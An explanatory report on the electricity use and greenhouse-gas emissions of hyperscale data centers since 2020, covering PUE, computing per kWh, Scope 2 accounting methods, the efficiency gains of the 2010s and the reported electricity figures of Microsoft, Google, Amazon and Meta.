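# Electricity use and emissions of hyperscale data centers since 2020, and whether efficiency has kept pace with AI demand

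## How data centers use electricity and how their emissions are counted

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Web search, email, video streaming, company records and artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on data centers. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or kWh), which was 1.5% of the world's total. The agency found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that their electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and that use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%.

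The largest sites, known as hyperscale data centers, are used mainly by a few companies, especially Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Large cloud companies have roughly tripled their electricity use since 2020. Over the same period, engineers have improved chips, cooling and software so that data centers do far more work with each unit of electricity. Whether efficiency has kept pace with demand for AI depends partly on how much each has grown and partly on how emissions are counted, because the accounting method can change a company's reported emissions by a factor of five.

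### What counts as hyperscale

Studies define hyperscale data centers differently. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, identified them by operator (a large cloud or content company, or a landlord serving such companies at scale), electrical capacity in the tens of megawatts (MW), and large modular construction visible in satellite images. They set no minimum floor area because newer AI buildings can use much more power per square meter. The 403 US sites in their sample had an average capacity of 39.9 MW. The IEA describes a hyperscale site for AI as having a capacity of 100 MW or more, compared with 10 to 25 MW for a conventional data center, as Down To Earth reported in *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. A 100 MW minimum would exclude most of the 403 sites.

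A data center's capacity, given in megawatts, is the most power it can draw at one moment. Its yearly electricity use is given in terawatt-hours. A 40 MW site running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 0.35 TWh. Real sites run below capacity. Guidi and colleagues assume an average load of 58% in their central case, at which the same site would use about 0.2 TWh. News stories about new data centers usually give capacity, and converting that figure directly into yearly use gives too high a number.

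The two main types of smaller data center are enterprise centers, which serve only the company that owns them, and colocation centers, which rent space and power to many tenants. Cloud companies also rent colocation space, so some of their computing happens in buildings they do not own. By 2023 hyperscale and colocation sites held 74% of servers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

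### Where the electricity goes

According to the IEA, servers, the computers that do the processing, use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, storage systems about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling varies most, from about 7% in an efficient hyperscale site to more than 30% in an inefficient enterprise one. Much of the remainder goes to lighting and to losses in power conversion. Current from the grid passes through transformers and an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that bridges outages, and loses some energy as heat. The model of US data centers in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assumes that these battery systems pass on 90 to 99% of the electricity in hyperscale sites but only 77 to 85% in the smallest ones.

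Every server has a general-purpose processor. Servers for AI usually add accelerators, chips built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI needs. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates. Google and Amazon have their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium. Accelerators are used for training, which makes an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

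A server draws power even when it has nothing to do, so the share of its capacity that is at work, its utilization, matters a good deal. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, an update of the 2024 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculate average power as follows:

Average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

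A hypothetical server that draws 10 kilowatts when fully busy and 2 when idle would average 3.6 kilowatts at 20% utilization and 8.4 at 80%. At the higher rate, it would do four times the work using 2.3 times the electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate that AI training servers run at 80% utilization, but they expect inference servers to reach only 20% by 2030, because operators must install enough machines for the busiest hours and many of those machines sit idle the rest of the day. Virtualization lets operators use fewer machines by running several virtual machines on one physical server. Moving the work of two of these hypothetical servers, each 20% busy, onto one would cut their total power from 7.2 kilowatts to 5.2, because the operator could switch off the other server and save its idle power.

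Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a data center's overhead, is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. If a site takes in 120 million kWh a year and 100 million reach the servers, storage and network, its PUE is 1.2. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google uses 0.09 units of overhead electricity for each unit of computing electricity, compared with 0.54 for the average respondent to an industry survey, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* by Kate Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer.

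PUE has two weaknesses as a measure of efficiency. First, it cannot fall below 1, so little can be saved once it is close to that limit. At a PUE of 1.09, overhead is 8% of the site's electricity, and eliminating all cooling and conversion losses would save no more than that. Second, PUE does not measure how much work the servers do with the electricity they use. Suppose the owner of the site with a PUE of 1.2 installs new servers that do the same work on 50 million kWh instead of 100 million, and overhead falls from 20 million to 12 million. The site's total use falls from 120 million kWh to 62 million, but its PUE rises to 1.24.

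### Computing per kWh and the test of keeping pace

A better measure is computing per kWh, the amount of computing that a site does with one kilowatt-hour. It takes in the chips, how busy they are, the software and the building's overhead. It also gives the first of two identities on which everything later depends:

Electricity = computing ÷ computing per kWh

Electricity use equals the amount of computing divided by computing per kWh, so efficiency keeps pace only if computing per kWh grows by at least the same factor as computing. If a company does 10 times as much computing as it did five years ago, and each kWh does 4 times as much, its electricity use is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, times what it was. Electricity use grows this much even though a fourfold efficiency gain in five years would be very good in most industries. In this example, computing grew by 58% per year, efficiency by 32% and electricity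 use by 20%.

Efficiency comparisons need a consistent unit of computing, which is difficult to achieve with AI. The unit can be an arithmetic operation or a task, such as answering a question. The IEA reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses, such as video generation or agents that work through many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text reply. If efficiency is measured per request without accounting for the type of request, it may appear to fall even when every chip and program has improved.

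The two factors are not independent. Efficiency makes computing cheaper, so people use more of it. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that this extra use cancels. If a service uses 100 million kWh and its efficiency doubles, its owner might expect to save 50 million kWh. If the lower price leads customers to use the service 40% more, it needs 70 million kWh and saves only 30 million. The other 20 million kWh of the expected saving is lost, which is a rebound of 40%. Only growth caused by the efficiency gain counts as rebound. A company that builds more because investors are keen on AI would have built much of it anyway, and separating the two causes takes evidence beyond the identity.

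### From electricity to emissions

The second identity turns electricity into greenhouse gases:

Emissions = electricity × carbon per kWh + fuel burned on site + embodied emissions

"Carbon" here means all greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. "Electricity" in this formula means what the company buys. Power from its own generators is counted only as fuel, so that it isn't counted twice. For most sites that fuel has been diesel or gas for backup, but developers in the United States who face long waits for a grid connection are now planning gas plants beside their data centers. The IEA's satellite tracking found land clearing or construction under way at about a fifth of these projects. Embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and buildings. Running servers more efficiently does not reduce these emissions, and replacing old servers early with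 better ones adds to them.

Companies sort the same emissions into three "scopes", following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development:

- **Scope 1** is the company's own fuel, plus leaks of refrigerant from its cooling equipment.
- **Scope 2** is the energy it buys, which for a cloud company is nearly all electricity.
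- **Scope 3** is everything at its suppliers and in the use of its products. Embodied emissions belong here.

The scopes are less distinct in practice. Google's parent company, Alphabet, counts the electricity used by its own machines in leased data centers under Scope 2, but counts overhead electricity at colocation sites under Scope 3, according to the notes to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its 2025 figures. Alphabet counts the embodied emissions of its servers and buildings under "capital goods", and uses data from suppliers and other partners to calculate only about 7% of that category. It estimates most of the rest from models of how products are made or from the amount of money it spent.

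Scope 2 causes the most confusion because the rules require most companies to report it twice. The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average emissions of the grids where the company uses it. The market-based method also takes account of the company's contractual purchases, usually energy certificates. Each certificate is a tradable claim to one megawatt-hour (1,000 kWh) of renewable generation. Companies often get certificates through long-term contracts to buy a wind or solar farm's output, but they can also buy them "unbundled", without the electricity.

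Alder Cloud, an invented company, runs all its data centers on one grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. In its first year it uses 1 TWh and buys certificates for 0.8 TWh of wind power. In its second year it uses 2 TWh and buys certificates for 1.8 TWh.

| Alder Cloud | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 1 TWh | 2 TWh |
| Covered by certificates | 0.8 TWh | 1.8 TWh |
| Location-based emissions | 400,000 tons | 800,000 tons |
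| Market-based emissions | 80,000 tons | 80,000 tons |

Both rows of emissions are correct under the rules. In the first year they differ by a factor of five, close to the real gap at Alphabet in 2025 (15.1 million metric tons location-based, 2.8 million market-based). By the second year Alder Cloud has doubled its electricity use, and it is true both that its location-based emissions doubled and that its market-based emissions did not rise. The location-based total is more useful for judging efficiency because buying certificates doesn't change it, though it will also fall if the grid gets cleaner. The market-based total better reflects what the company has paid for.

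Another problem with the market-based figure is how to count the 0.2 TWh that Alder Cloud left uncovered. Other customers have bought claims to some of the clean power on the same grid, so the remaining power should count as dirtier than average. Full figures for this "residual mix" exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, companies such as Alphabet use other emission factors, so two customers may count the same clean electricity, according to the notes to the Ernst & Young review.

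Companies generally match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so solar power from a June afternoon can cover a server that ran on a December night. If only 0.5 TWh of Alder Cloud's wind power had come in the hours when its data centers could use it, hourly matching would give a market-based total of 200,000 tons in the first year. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed hourly matching for large organizations, along with a requirement that the clean power could plausibly reach the place of use. Support was low, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Many respondents feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy, while others thought that looser rules do little to get new wind and solar farms built. Trellis reported in *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* that only 22% of respondents,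 and 12% of businesses, strongly favored hourly matching. In July 2026 the standards board asked its experts to work on several alternatives. The result will go into a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. The GHG Protocol (2026) plans a consultation for the second quarter of 2027, and Argus Media reports that the standard will be published in late 2028.

Even hourly matching would only divide existing emissions among customers more finely. Neither Scope 2 total measures how much building a data center increases a power system's emissions.

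### The kinds of evidence

Company reports are the best source for total electricity use because they draw largely on meters and bills, but a company-wide total usually combines AI with every other service and includes offices. Outside checks on these reports are fairly light. For example, Ernst & Young gave Alphabet "limited assurance", which takes substantially less work than a full examination.

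Outside researchers' models can separate electricity uses that companies report together. A bottom-up model multiplies the number of each kind of equipment by the electricity it uses, then by PUE, so it can estimate AI servers' share of electricity use. Its main weakness is the equipment count, because neither chip makers nor their customers publish full figures. Guidi and colleagues started from a list of buildings instead, so they can show where electricity is used but not what the computers use it for.

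Measurements of equipment and tasks come closest to showing how much computing is done per kWh, but each covers only one machine or one kind of request under known conditions. For example, idle AI servers drew 20% of their rated maximum power in laboratory measurements, but industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the figure might reach 50% in commercial use, where operators keep machines ready to respond quickly.

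Forecasts depend on assumptions about chip deliveries and use. Chip orders provide some evidence for those assumptions six months to two years ahead. Beyond that, forecasts can change quickly. Expected shipments of AI chips in 2030 fell by as much as half between successive editions of the market data that Smith and colleagues use.

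## Why electricity use barely grew in the 2010s

For most of the 2010s, efficiency kept pace with computing. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's data centers used 194 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same period, computing grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level, so computing per kWh must have risen about sixfold. Computing grew by about 26% a year, computing per kWh by about 25% and electricity use by less than 1%. According to *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures*, a summary from Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory where two of the researchers worked, the team noted that energy efficiency in aviation and industry was improving only about a tenth as fast.

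Data centers' electricity use in the United States rose by 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by only about 4% from 2010 to 2014 (Berkeley Lab, 2016). The recession that began in 2008 explains part of the slowdown. *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018) found that use dropped in 2009 and grew only slightly even after the recession ended.

The 550% figure is the growth in compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers. A virtual machine on a 2018 server could do much more work than one on a 2010 server. Shehabi and colleagues used a different measure for the United States: the number of processors needed to do all the work if each ran at full capacity. That number rose from 4.1 million in 2010 to 7.9 million in 2017. Because the newer processors were also much faster, they estimated that computing itself grew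 roughly tenfold. If the same was true worldwide, the 550% figure is too low, and efficiency improved by more than sixfold.

### Counting the machines

No official statistics on data centers' electricity use existed at the time for the world or most countries. The easiest way to estimate it was to scale up an old figure in line with internet traffic or investment, and some researchers who did this concluded that use had doubled since 2010. Masanet and Lei (2020) object in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that this method accounts for the factors that increase electricity use but misses most of those that limit it.

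Masanet and colleagues instead built a bottom-up model, with separate results for each kind of equipment, type of data center and region of the world. Four of them wrote a 2018 study of the United States that explains the calculations in a very similar model. They divided data centers into 11 types, from a closet in an office to a hyperscale site. They took the numbers of servers, storage drives and network ports from shipment data sold by IDC, a market research firm, and estimated how much power each kind of server draws and how busy it is in each type of data center. For example, they assumed that a common server with two processors drew 216 watts when idle and 365 at full load in 2010. They assumed utilization was 10% in companies' own data centers and 40% in hyperscale ones.

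### What held electricity use down

Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the authors of the global study, gives these changes between 2010 and 2018:

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | up 30% |
| Servers per compute instance | down by a factor of 5 |
| Server electricity per computation | down by a factor of 4 |
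| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Drive electricity per terabyte stored | down by a factor of almost 10 |
| PUE | down 25% |
| Total electricity | up 6% |

The gains in the table overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. A faster processor uses less electricity per computation and also has room for more virtual machines, so the same improvement appears in two rows. Multiplying a fivefold gain from fewer servers, a fourfold gain per computation and a 25% lower PUE would give about a 27-fold gain, more than four times the improvement per compute instance reported in the paper.

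Electricity use barely grew partly because operators ran 6.5 times as many virtual machines on only 1.3 times as many servers. The fall in PUE then offset most of the remaining growth. If total electricity use rose by 6% while PUE fell by 25%, the electricity reaching the computing equipment must have risen by about 41%. At the 2010 level of PUE, data centers would have used about 273 TWh in 2018 instead of 205.

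### Virtualization

Before virtualization, companies commonly gave each application its own server, and most of these servers did little work. Moving several applications onto one server let the owner switch off the others.

Suppose a server draws 250 watts when idle and 500 at full load, with power rising in a straight line in between. Ten servers at 10% utilization draw 275 watts each, or 2,750 in total. Two servers at 50% utilization can do the same work, and they draw 375 watts each, or 750 in total.

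| Utilization | Servers needed for the same work | Total power | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2,750 W | |
| 50% | 2 | 750 W | 73% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 583 W | 22% |
| 100% | 1 | 500 W | 14% |

(A third of a server is not a problem at scale: 300 servers at 50% become 200 at 75%.)

The work takes 250 watts in every row. The rest is idle power, which falls from 2,500 watts with ten servers to 500 with two. Because turning off eight servers removes most of the idle power, raising utilization from 50% to 75% cuts the remaining total by only 22%. Virtualization cannot bring the total below 500 watts, and operators stop well short of that because they need spare capacity for busy periods. The virtualization software also uses some capacity. Shehabi and colleagues allow five percentage points for it, which would put the two servers at 55% and raise their total power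 from 750 watts to 775.

Earlier surveys that Shehabi and colleagues cite found that 10 to 30% of servers in US data centers were switched on but unused, often because nobody remembered what they were for. Removing these servers saves all the electricity they use, but owners can make this improvement only once.

Hyperscale operators had made most of these gains by 2020, while other companies still had much room to improve. Shehabi and colleagues projected utilization of 50% in hyperscale data centers that year but only 15% in companies' own data centers. An Amazon-commissioned 451 Research survey of 515 organizations in five Asia-Pacific countries also found utilization of just under 15% in those companies' own data centers.

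### From server rooms to the cloud

Many companies moved work from underused servers to cloud providers, which had higher utilization and better cooling. In the US model's figures for 2010, a two-processor server at 10% utilization drew 231 watts, or 600 watts with overhead in a small server room with a PUE of 2.60. The same server in a hyperscale data center ran at 40% utilization and drew 276 watts, or 345 with overhead at a PUE of 1.25. It did four times the work on 57% of the electricity, which is seven times as much computing per kWh without any improvement in the chips. Dale Sartor, an engineer at Berkeley Lab, attributed most of the decade's efficiency gains to this shift to big operators.

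In the model's projections for 2020, a hyperscale data center does 4.9 times as much computing per kWh as a small server room and 3.3 times as much as a large data center that a company runs for itself. This advantage shrinks as the remaining small sites become more efficient.

Amazon still uses a figure of this kind to promote its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, research estimates that data is processed 4.1 times more efficiently when a business moves from its own data center to AWS. The consultancy Accenture did the research and AWS paid for it. In *How moving onto the AWS cloud reduces carbon emissions* (2024), Accenture compared two jobs in four regions. One was running an AI model that reads documents such as invoices and passports, at a million requests an hour. The other was storing files. The results show how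 many times more energy-efficient each job was on AWS:

| Region | AI document processing | File storage |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| United States and Canada | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Europe | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Asia Pacific | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The 4.1 figure is the highest of eight results. It comes from one AI job in Brazil, where Accenture found the widest gap in PUE between AWS and other data centers. Accenture wrote "up to 4.1 times", but Amazon's 2025 summary leaves out "up to". Accenture simulated both sides of the comparison instead of measuring real customers, and AWS supplied the inputs for its own side.

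The range is still believable. Accenture assumed similar processors and the same type of GPU on both sides, so the advantage comes mainly from less idle capacity and lower overhead, and the US model gives ratios of about the same size for those two causes. However, the 4.1 figure compares two places at one time. It measures a customer's one-time gain from moving, so it cannot show whether AWS's own data centers are becoming more efficient each year.

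### Better chips, drives and cooling

Processors did more computing at full load for about the same power, and they wasted less power when idle. In test results that Shehabi and colleagues cite, servers' maximum power stayed roughly constant from 2007 to 2015 while their processors became much faster. Idle power was about 60% of maximum power in 2010, and in the US model it falls to about 40% by 2020. Lower idle power helped most in lightly used servers, so it also made virtualization somewhat less valuable.

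Storage drives improved even faster, mainly because each one held more. In the US model, a typical hard disk goes from 0.9 terabytes and 11.3 watts in 2010 to 10 terabytes and 6.5 watts in 2020, cutting power per terabyte by a factor of 19. But worldwide storage capacity grew 26-fold from 2010 to 2018 while electricity per terabyte fell almost tenfold, so drives used more than two and a half times as much electricity. Total data center electricity use could still stay nearly flat because storage was a small part of it.

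PUE fell partly because operators improved their cooling. Many large data centers installed economizers, which use cool outside conditions to remove heat so the chillers run less. In the US model, the average PUE falls about 20%, from 1.9 in 2010 to 1.51 in 2020, but no single type of data center improves by more than about 10%. The rest of the fall comes from computing moving from buildings with a high PUE to buildings with a low one. Hyperscale sites go from 1.25 to 1.13, which leaves little overhead to remove.

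Shehabi and colleagues also estimated what would have happened without most of these changes. In their "frozen efficiency" case, processors become faster as they actually did, but utilization, idle power, PUE and the power of drives and network ports stay at 2010 levels. US data centers then need 35 million servers in 2020 instead of 18 million, and use nearly 170 TWh instead of about 73. In a "best practices" case, every type of data center adopts the most efficient methods already in wide use, and electricity use falls to 45 TWh. Known methods could therefore save about 125 TWh a year by 2020, and the industry was on course to achieve nearly 80% of that saving. Most of the remaining savings were in small and company-run data centers, whose share of computing was shrinking.

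### Doubts about the data

The accuracy of the global estimate depends on how well it counts the world's equipment. Mytton and Ashtine's *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022) reviewed 46 publications on data centers' energy use and found that 43% relied on IDC and 30% on Cisco, a maker of network equipment. The global study takes its definition of a compute instance from Cisco. IDC sells its data privately, and many of the older Cisco documents are no longer online, so outsiders often cannot check the original inputs. Masanet and colleagues did publish their model and datasets, according to UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan*, so their calculations are easier to check than most. They had less data on Asia, and Masanet and Lei called for better data on China in particular, where capacity was growing quickly.

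Mytton, in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, considers only two research groups' global models credible: those of Masanet and colleagues and of the Borderstep Institute in Germany. Borderstep estimated that data centers used 350 to 500 TWh of electricity in 2021, roughly double what Masanet and colleagues found for 2018. Part of the difference is that Borderstep includes cryptocurrency mining and Masanet and colleagues do not. Estimates from mid-2022 put Bitcoin alone at about 80 to 130 TWh a year.

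In 2020, Masanet and colleagues projected that data centers would use about 210 TWh in 2023 if trends at the time continued. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, estimate that they used 300 to 380 TWh. Both figures exclude cryptocurrency, so it cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap is probably real growth, since the four largest operators alone went from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023. The rest could be growth at other operators, or the model's starting estimate of 205 TWh could have been too low. A large error in that estimate seems unlikely, because a second research group, which Kamiya and Coroamă cite, also arrived at around 200 TWh for 2020.

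The US model has another gap that mattered more later. It treats GPUs as having no effect on servers' electricity use before 2020, because only about 5% of servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained one. Its equations still include a term for GPUs so that later researchers could fill it in.

### The authors' warning

None of the researchers expected the plateau to last without new technology. Koomey wrote that known ways to save electricity could hold use roughly constant while computing doubled once more after 2018, if companies and governments kept pushing for efficiency. At the growth rate of the previous eight years, that doubling would take about three years. Masanet warned in Berkeley Lab's summary of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

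In 2018, Shehabi and colleagues had already given the main reason to expect efficiency gains to slow. As more computing moves into the most efficient data centers, less can be gained by moving the rest, and further gains have to come from improving those data centers themselves. They also expected processors to improve more slowly. Demand for computing showed no sign of slowing, and Masanet and Lei identified AI as the kind of computing most likely to grow faster than efficiency in the 2020s.

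## What cloud companies report about their electricity use

Microsoft and Google publish electricity figures that go back to 2020 or earlier. In 2025 Microsoft used 3.4 times as much electricity as in 2020, and Google's data centers used 2.9 times as much. The table gives both companies' figures in TWh. Amazon and Meta report differently and are covered later in this section.

| Year | Microsoft, whole company (year to June 30) | Change | Google, data centers only (calendar year) | Change |
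|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | | 14.4 | |
| 2021 | 13.6 | 26% | about 17 (interpolated) | |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 33% | about 20.7 (derived) | |
| 2023 | 23.6 | 30% | about 24.3 (derived) | 17% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 27% | 30.8 | 27% |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 24% | 42 | almost 39% |

Microsoft's figures come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives Google's totals for 2020 and 2024. Google's 2022 and 2023 figures are calculated backward from the 2024 total, using the growth rates in its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025). They are consistent with S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), which found that Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022. That would put the 2022 total below 21 TWh. The 2021 figure is based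 on the assumption that growth was the same in 2021 and 2022.

Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so it ended six months before Google's 2025 did. Averaging Microsoft's fiscal 2024 and 2025 gives about 33.4 TWh for calendar year 2024, close to the 32.1 TWh that all of Google used that year. The two companies' combined use was equal to roughly 15% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimates all data centers used in 2024.

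### Microsoft

Microsoft's electricity use grew by an average of 28% a year from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025. The growth rate has fallen every year since fiscal 2022, but the amount added each year has kept rising, from 2.9 TWh in fiscal 2021 to 7.2 TWh in fiscal 2025. The fastest growth, 33%, came in the year to June 2022, which ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although Microsoft was already running AI systems by then.

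Microsoft's electricity use grew more slowly in North America than elsewhere. It roughly tripled there in five years, while use in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which Microsoft reports as one region, rose to 4.5 times the 2020 level. North America's share of the company's total fell from 65% to 56%.

The 2026 fact sheet also lists the electricity use of Microsoft-owned data centers in 29 metropolitan areas, each of which may have several data centers. The largest user is Boydton, Virginia, at 3.1 TWh in fiscal 2025. This is an average of 355 MW, about as much as 15 average US hyperscale sites from Guidi and colleagues' sample would use at a 58% load. Six other areas used more than 1 TWh each: Des Moines, San Antonio, Quincy in Washington State, Dublin, Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands, and Cheyenne. Together, the seven used about three quarters of the electricity on the list.

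All 29 locations add up to 15.9 TWh, which is less than half of the company's total. The share varies greatly by region:

| Region | All Microsoft electricity, fiscal 2025 | Owned data centers on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 21.6 TWh | 11.7 TWh | 54% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 3.5 TWh | 36% |
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 0.7 TWh | 13% |
| World | 37.0 TWh | 15.9 TWh | 43% |

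The list leaves out leased data centers, offices, the electricity Microsoft uses to test new data centers before they open, and some small sites that make up less than 1% of the owned total. Offices probably account for little of the missing 21 TWh, since all of Google's offices and other facilities use only about 1.4 TWh. Most of it therefore likely goes to leased data centers. If so, leased data centers use about half of Microsoft's electricity, and a much higher proportion in Asia.

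Researchers who model the electricity use of data centers in Boydton or Dublin from satellite images and permits can now check their estimates against Microsoft's figures for the same locations. The comparison is less useful where Microsoft mainly leases data centers. In Sydney, for example, the data centers it owns used less than 0.01 TWh.

### Google

Google's electricity use has grown faster each year since 2023. Its data centers used more than 42 TWh in 2025, up 11.8 TWh from 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The IEA's figures imply that electricity use by data centers worldwide rose by about 70 TWh that year, so Google accounted for roughly a sixth of the increase. The company as a whole used 43.6 TWh, slightly more than New Zealand. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) puts this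 at about 3.5 times Google's use in 2019.

Brandt puts the growth in Google's electricity use in 2025 at 37%, S&P Global at 38.4% and New Project Media at almost 39%. The rates differ mainly because the 37% appears to cover the whole company, while the higher figures cover only data centers. Google's offices and other facilities seem to have used about 1.4 TWh in both 2024 and 2025, so nearly all of the 11.8 TWh increase came from data centers. That increase is 37% of the company's 2024 total of about 31.8 TWh, and almost 39% of the data centers' 2024 total of about 30.4 TWh. New Project Media's full headline pairs the company's 43.6 TWh with the 39% increase for data centers.

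These 2024 totals, calculated from the 2025 figures, are both about 1% lower than the 32.1 and 30.8 TWh that Google first reported, probably because Google revised its 2024 data. A revision would also explain why the increase from the table's 30.8 TWh to 42 TWh is less than 39%.

Google's electricity use was growing quickly long before the AI boom. TechRadar gives an estimate of about 4 TWh for Google's data centers in 2014, which implies growth of more than 20% a year from 2014 to 2020. Growth averaged 24% a year from 2020 to 2025. In the 2010s, savings at less efficient data centers offset growth like this, but by 2025 they no longer did.

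Google says its growing electricity needs "aren’t solely driven by AI", and names Google Cloud, Search and YouTube as other causes. This is plausible because its electricity use was already growing before 2020, but these categories overlap with AI. Google Cloud rents AI chips to customers, and Google has built its Gemini AI models into its main products, so AI may account for part of a rise in electricity use at Cloud or Search.

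If electricity use at Google's data centers had kept growing at its 2023 rate of 17%, they would have used about 33 TWh in 2025, 9 TWh less than they actually used. AI is the most likely cause of most of that difference, and Brandt also links the 2025 surge in demand to AI. But 9 TWh is not an estimate of Google's AI electricity use, because AI already contributed to the 17% growth in 2023 and other services may have grown faster since then.

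### Amazon and Meta

The data tables in Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report* give no total for electricity. Amazon reports these figures instead:

- It matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year in a row.
- It has supported 712 carbon-free energy projects with a planned capacity of 42 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts).
- It added more data center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including more than 1.2 GW in the last three months.
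- Its data centers had an average PUE of 1.14.

Readers cannot work out Amazon's total electricity use from these figures. To calculate the matching percentage, Amazon adds the output of its renewable projects to the renewable power already on the grids where it operates, and divides the sum by its global electricity use. Amazon must therefore know its total use, but it publishes only the percentage. A company using 50 TWh and a company using 100 TWh could both report 100%. Readers cannot work out the total from the 42 GW either, because it includes projects that developers have not finished building.

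Amazon added 1.2 GW of data center capacity in a single quarter. At a 58% load, that capacity would use about 6 TWh a year, nearly as much as the increase in Microsoft's electricity use in fiscal 2025. This estimate is rough because customers may take months to fill new servers, and Amazon does not specify whether the 1.2 GW includes power for cooling.

Even if Amazon published a total, it would be hard to compare with the others because Amazon also runs warehouses, grocery stores and more than 52,700 electric delivery vans. To allow a comparison, Amazon would need to report data centers separately, as Google does.

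Meta has also matched 100% of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020, according to its *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025). As with Amazon, this percentage doesn't measure how much electricity the company used. Meta publishes more detailed environmental data in a separate Environmental Data Index. PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from a network of investors, cites the index and asks Meta to explain how its AI expansion fits with its climate commitments.

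By one estimate, the four largest operators used more than 110 TWh in 2023. Subtracting Microsoft's and Google's figures leaves about 60 TWh for Amazon and Meta, so a trend based only on Microsoft and Google covers less than half of the four companies' electricity use.

### Chinese companies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, collects electricity and emissions data from digital companies worldwide. Its 2026 report found that Chinese and US companies use most of the sector's electricity, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. Companies in East Asia and the Pacific used more electricity than those in any other region but got only 18.5% of it from renewable sources, compared with 68% for companies in North America.

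These regional figures do not show whether Chinese cloud companies use more electricity than American ones. The ITU's category of digital companies is much broader than cloud computing and includes telecom operators, whose mobile and internet networks use a great deal of electricity. The East Asia and Pacific region also includes large digital companies from countries other than China, such as Japan and South Korea. A comparison with Microsoft or Google would need data center electricity totals from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

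### What the totals leave unclear

Neither Microsoft nor Google divides its electricity total between AI and other computing. Microsoft's 37 TWh covers AI training, ordinary cloud services, email, online games and its offices. A company could measure its AI servers separately but would still have to decide how to count shared storage, shared networks and the ordinary processors that do part of an AI service's work.

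The totals also count electricity under the company that runs the computers, even when its customers use them. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers that run large AI workloads in its data centers, so the electricity for those workloads belongs in Amazon's total. If an AI developer moves its work from one cloud company to another, the first company's electricity use may fall and the second's may rise without any change in the amount of AI computing.

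Companies can also count leased data centers differently, which makes their totals harder to compare. Microsoft includes leased data centers that it controls in its company total but not in its list of locations. Google's parent, Alphabet, counts emissions from overhead electricity at colocation sites under Scope 3, and Ernst & Young's report puts these emissions at 555,000 tons in 2025. At the average emissions rate of the grids Google uses, that would correspond to about 1.6 TWh of electricity. If Google also excludes this electricity from its 43.6 TWh total, that total is nearly 4% too low for comparison with a company that includes it.

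Counting offices and other facilities as data centers causes only a small error at Google, where they account for about 3% of electricity use. Their share is probably also small at Microsoft, whose company total does not separate them. Mistaking total energy use for electricity use causes a similarly small error. Alphabet's total energy use was 44.05 TWh in 2025, about 0.4 TWh more than its electricity use, because it includes fuel and purchased heating and cooling.

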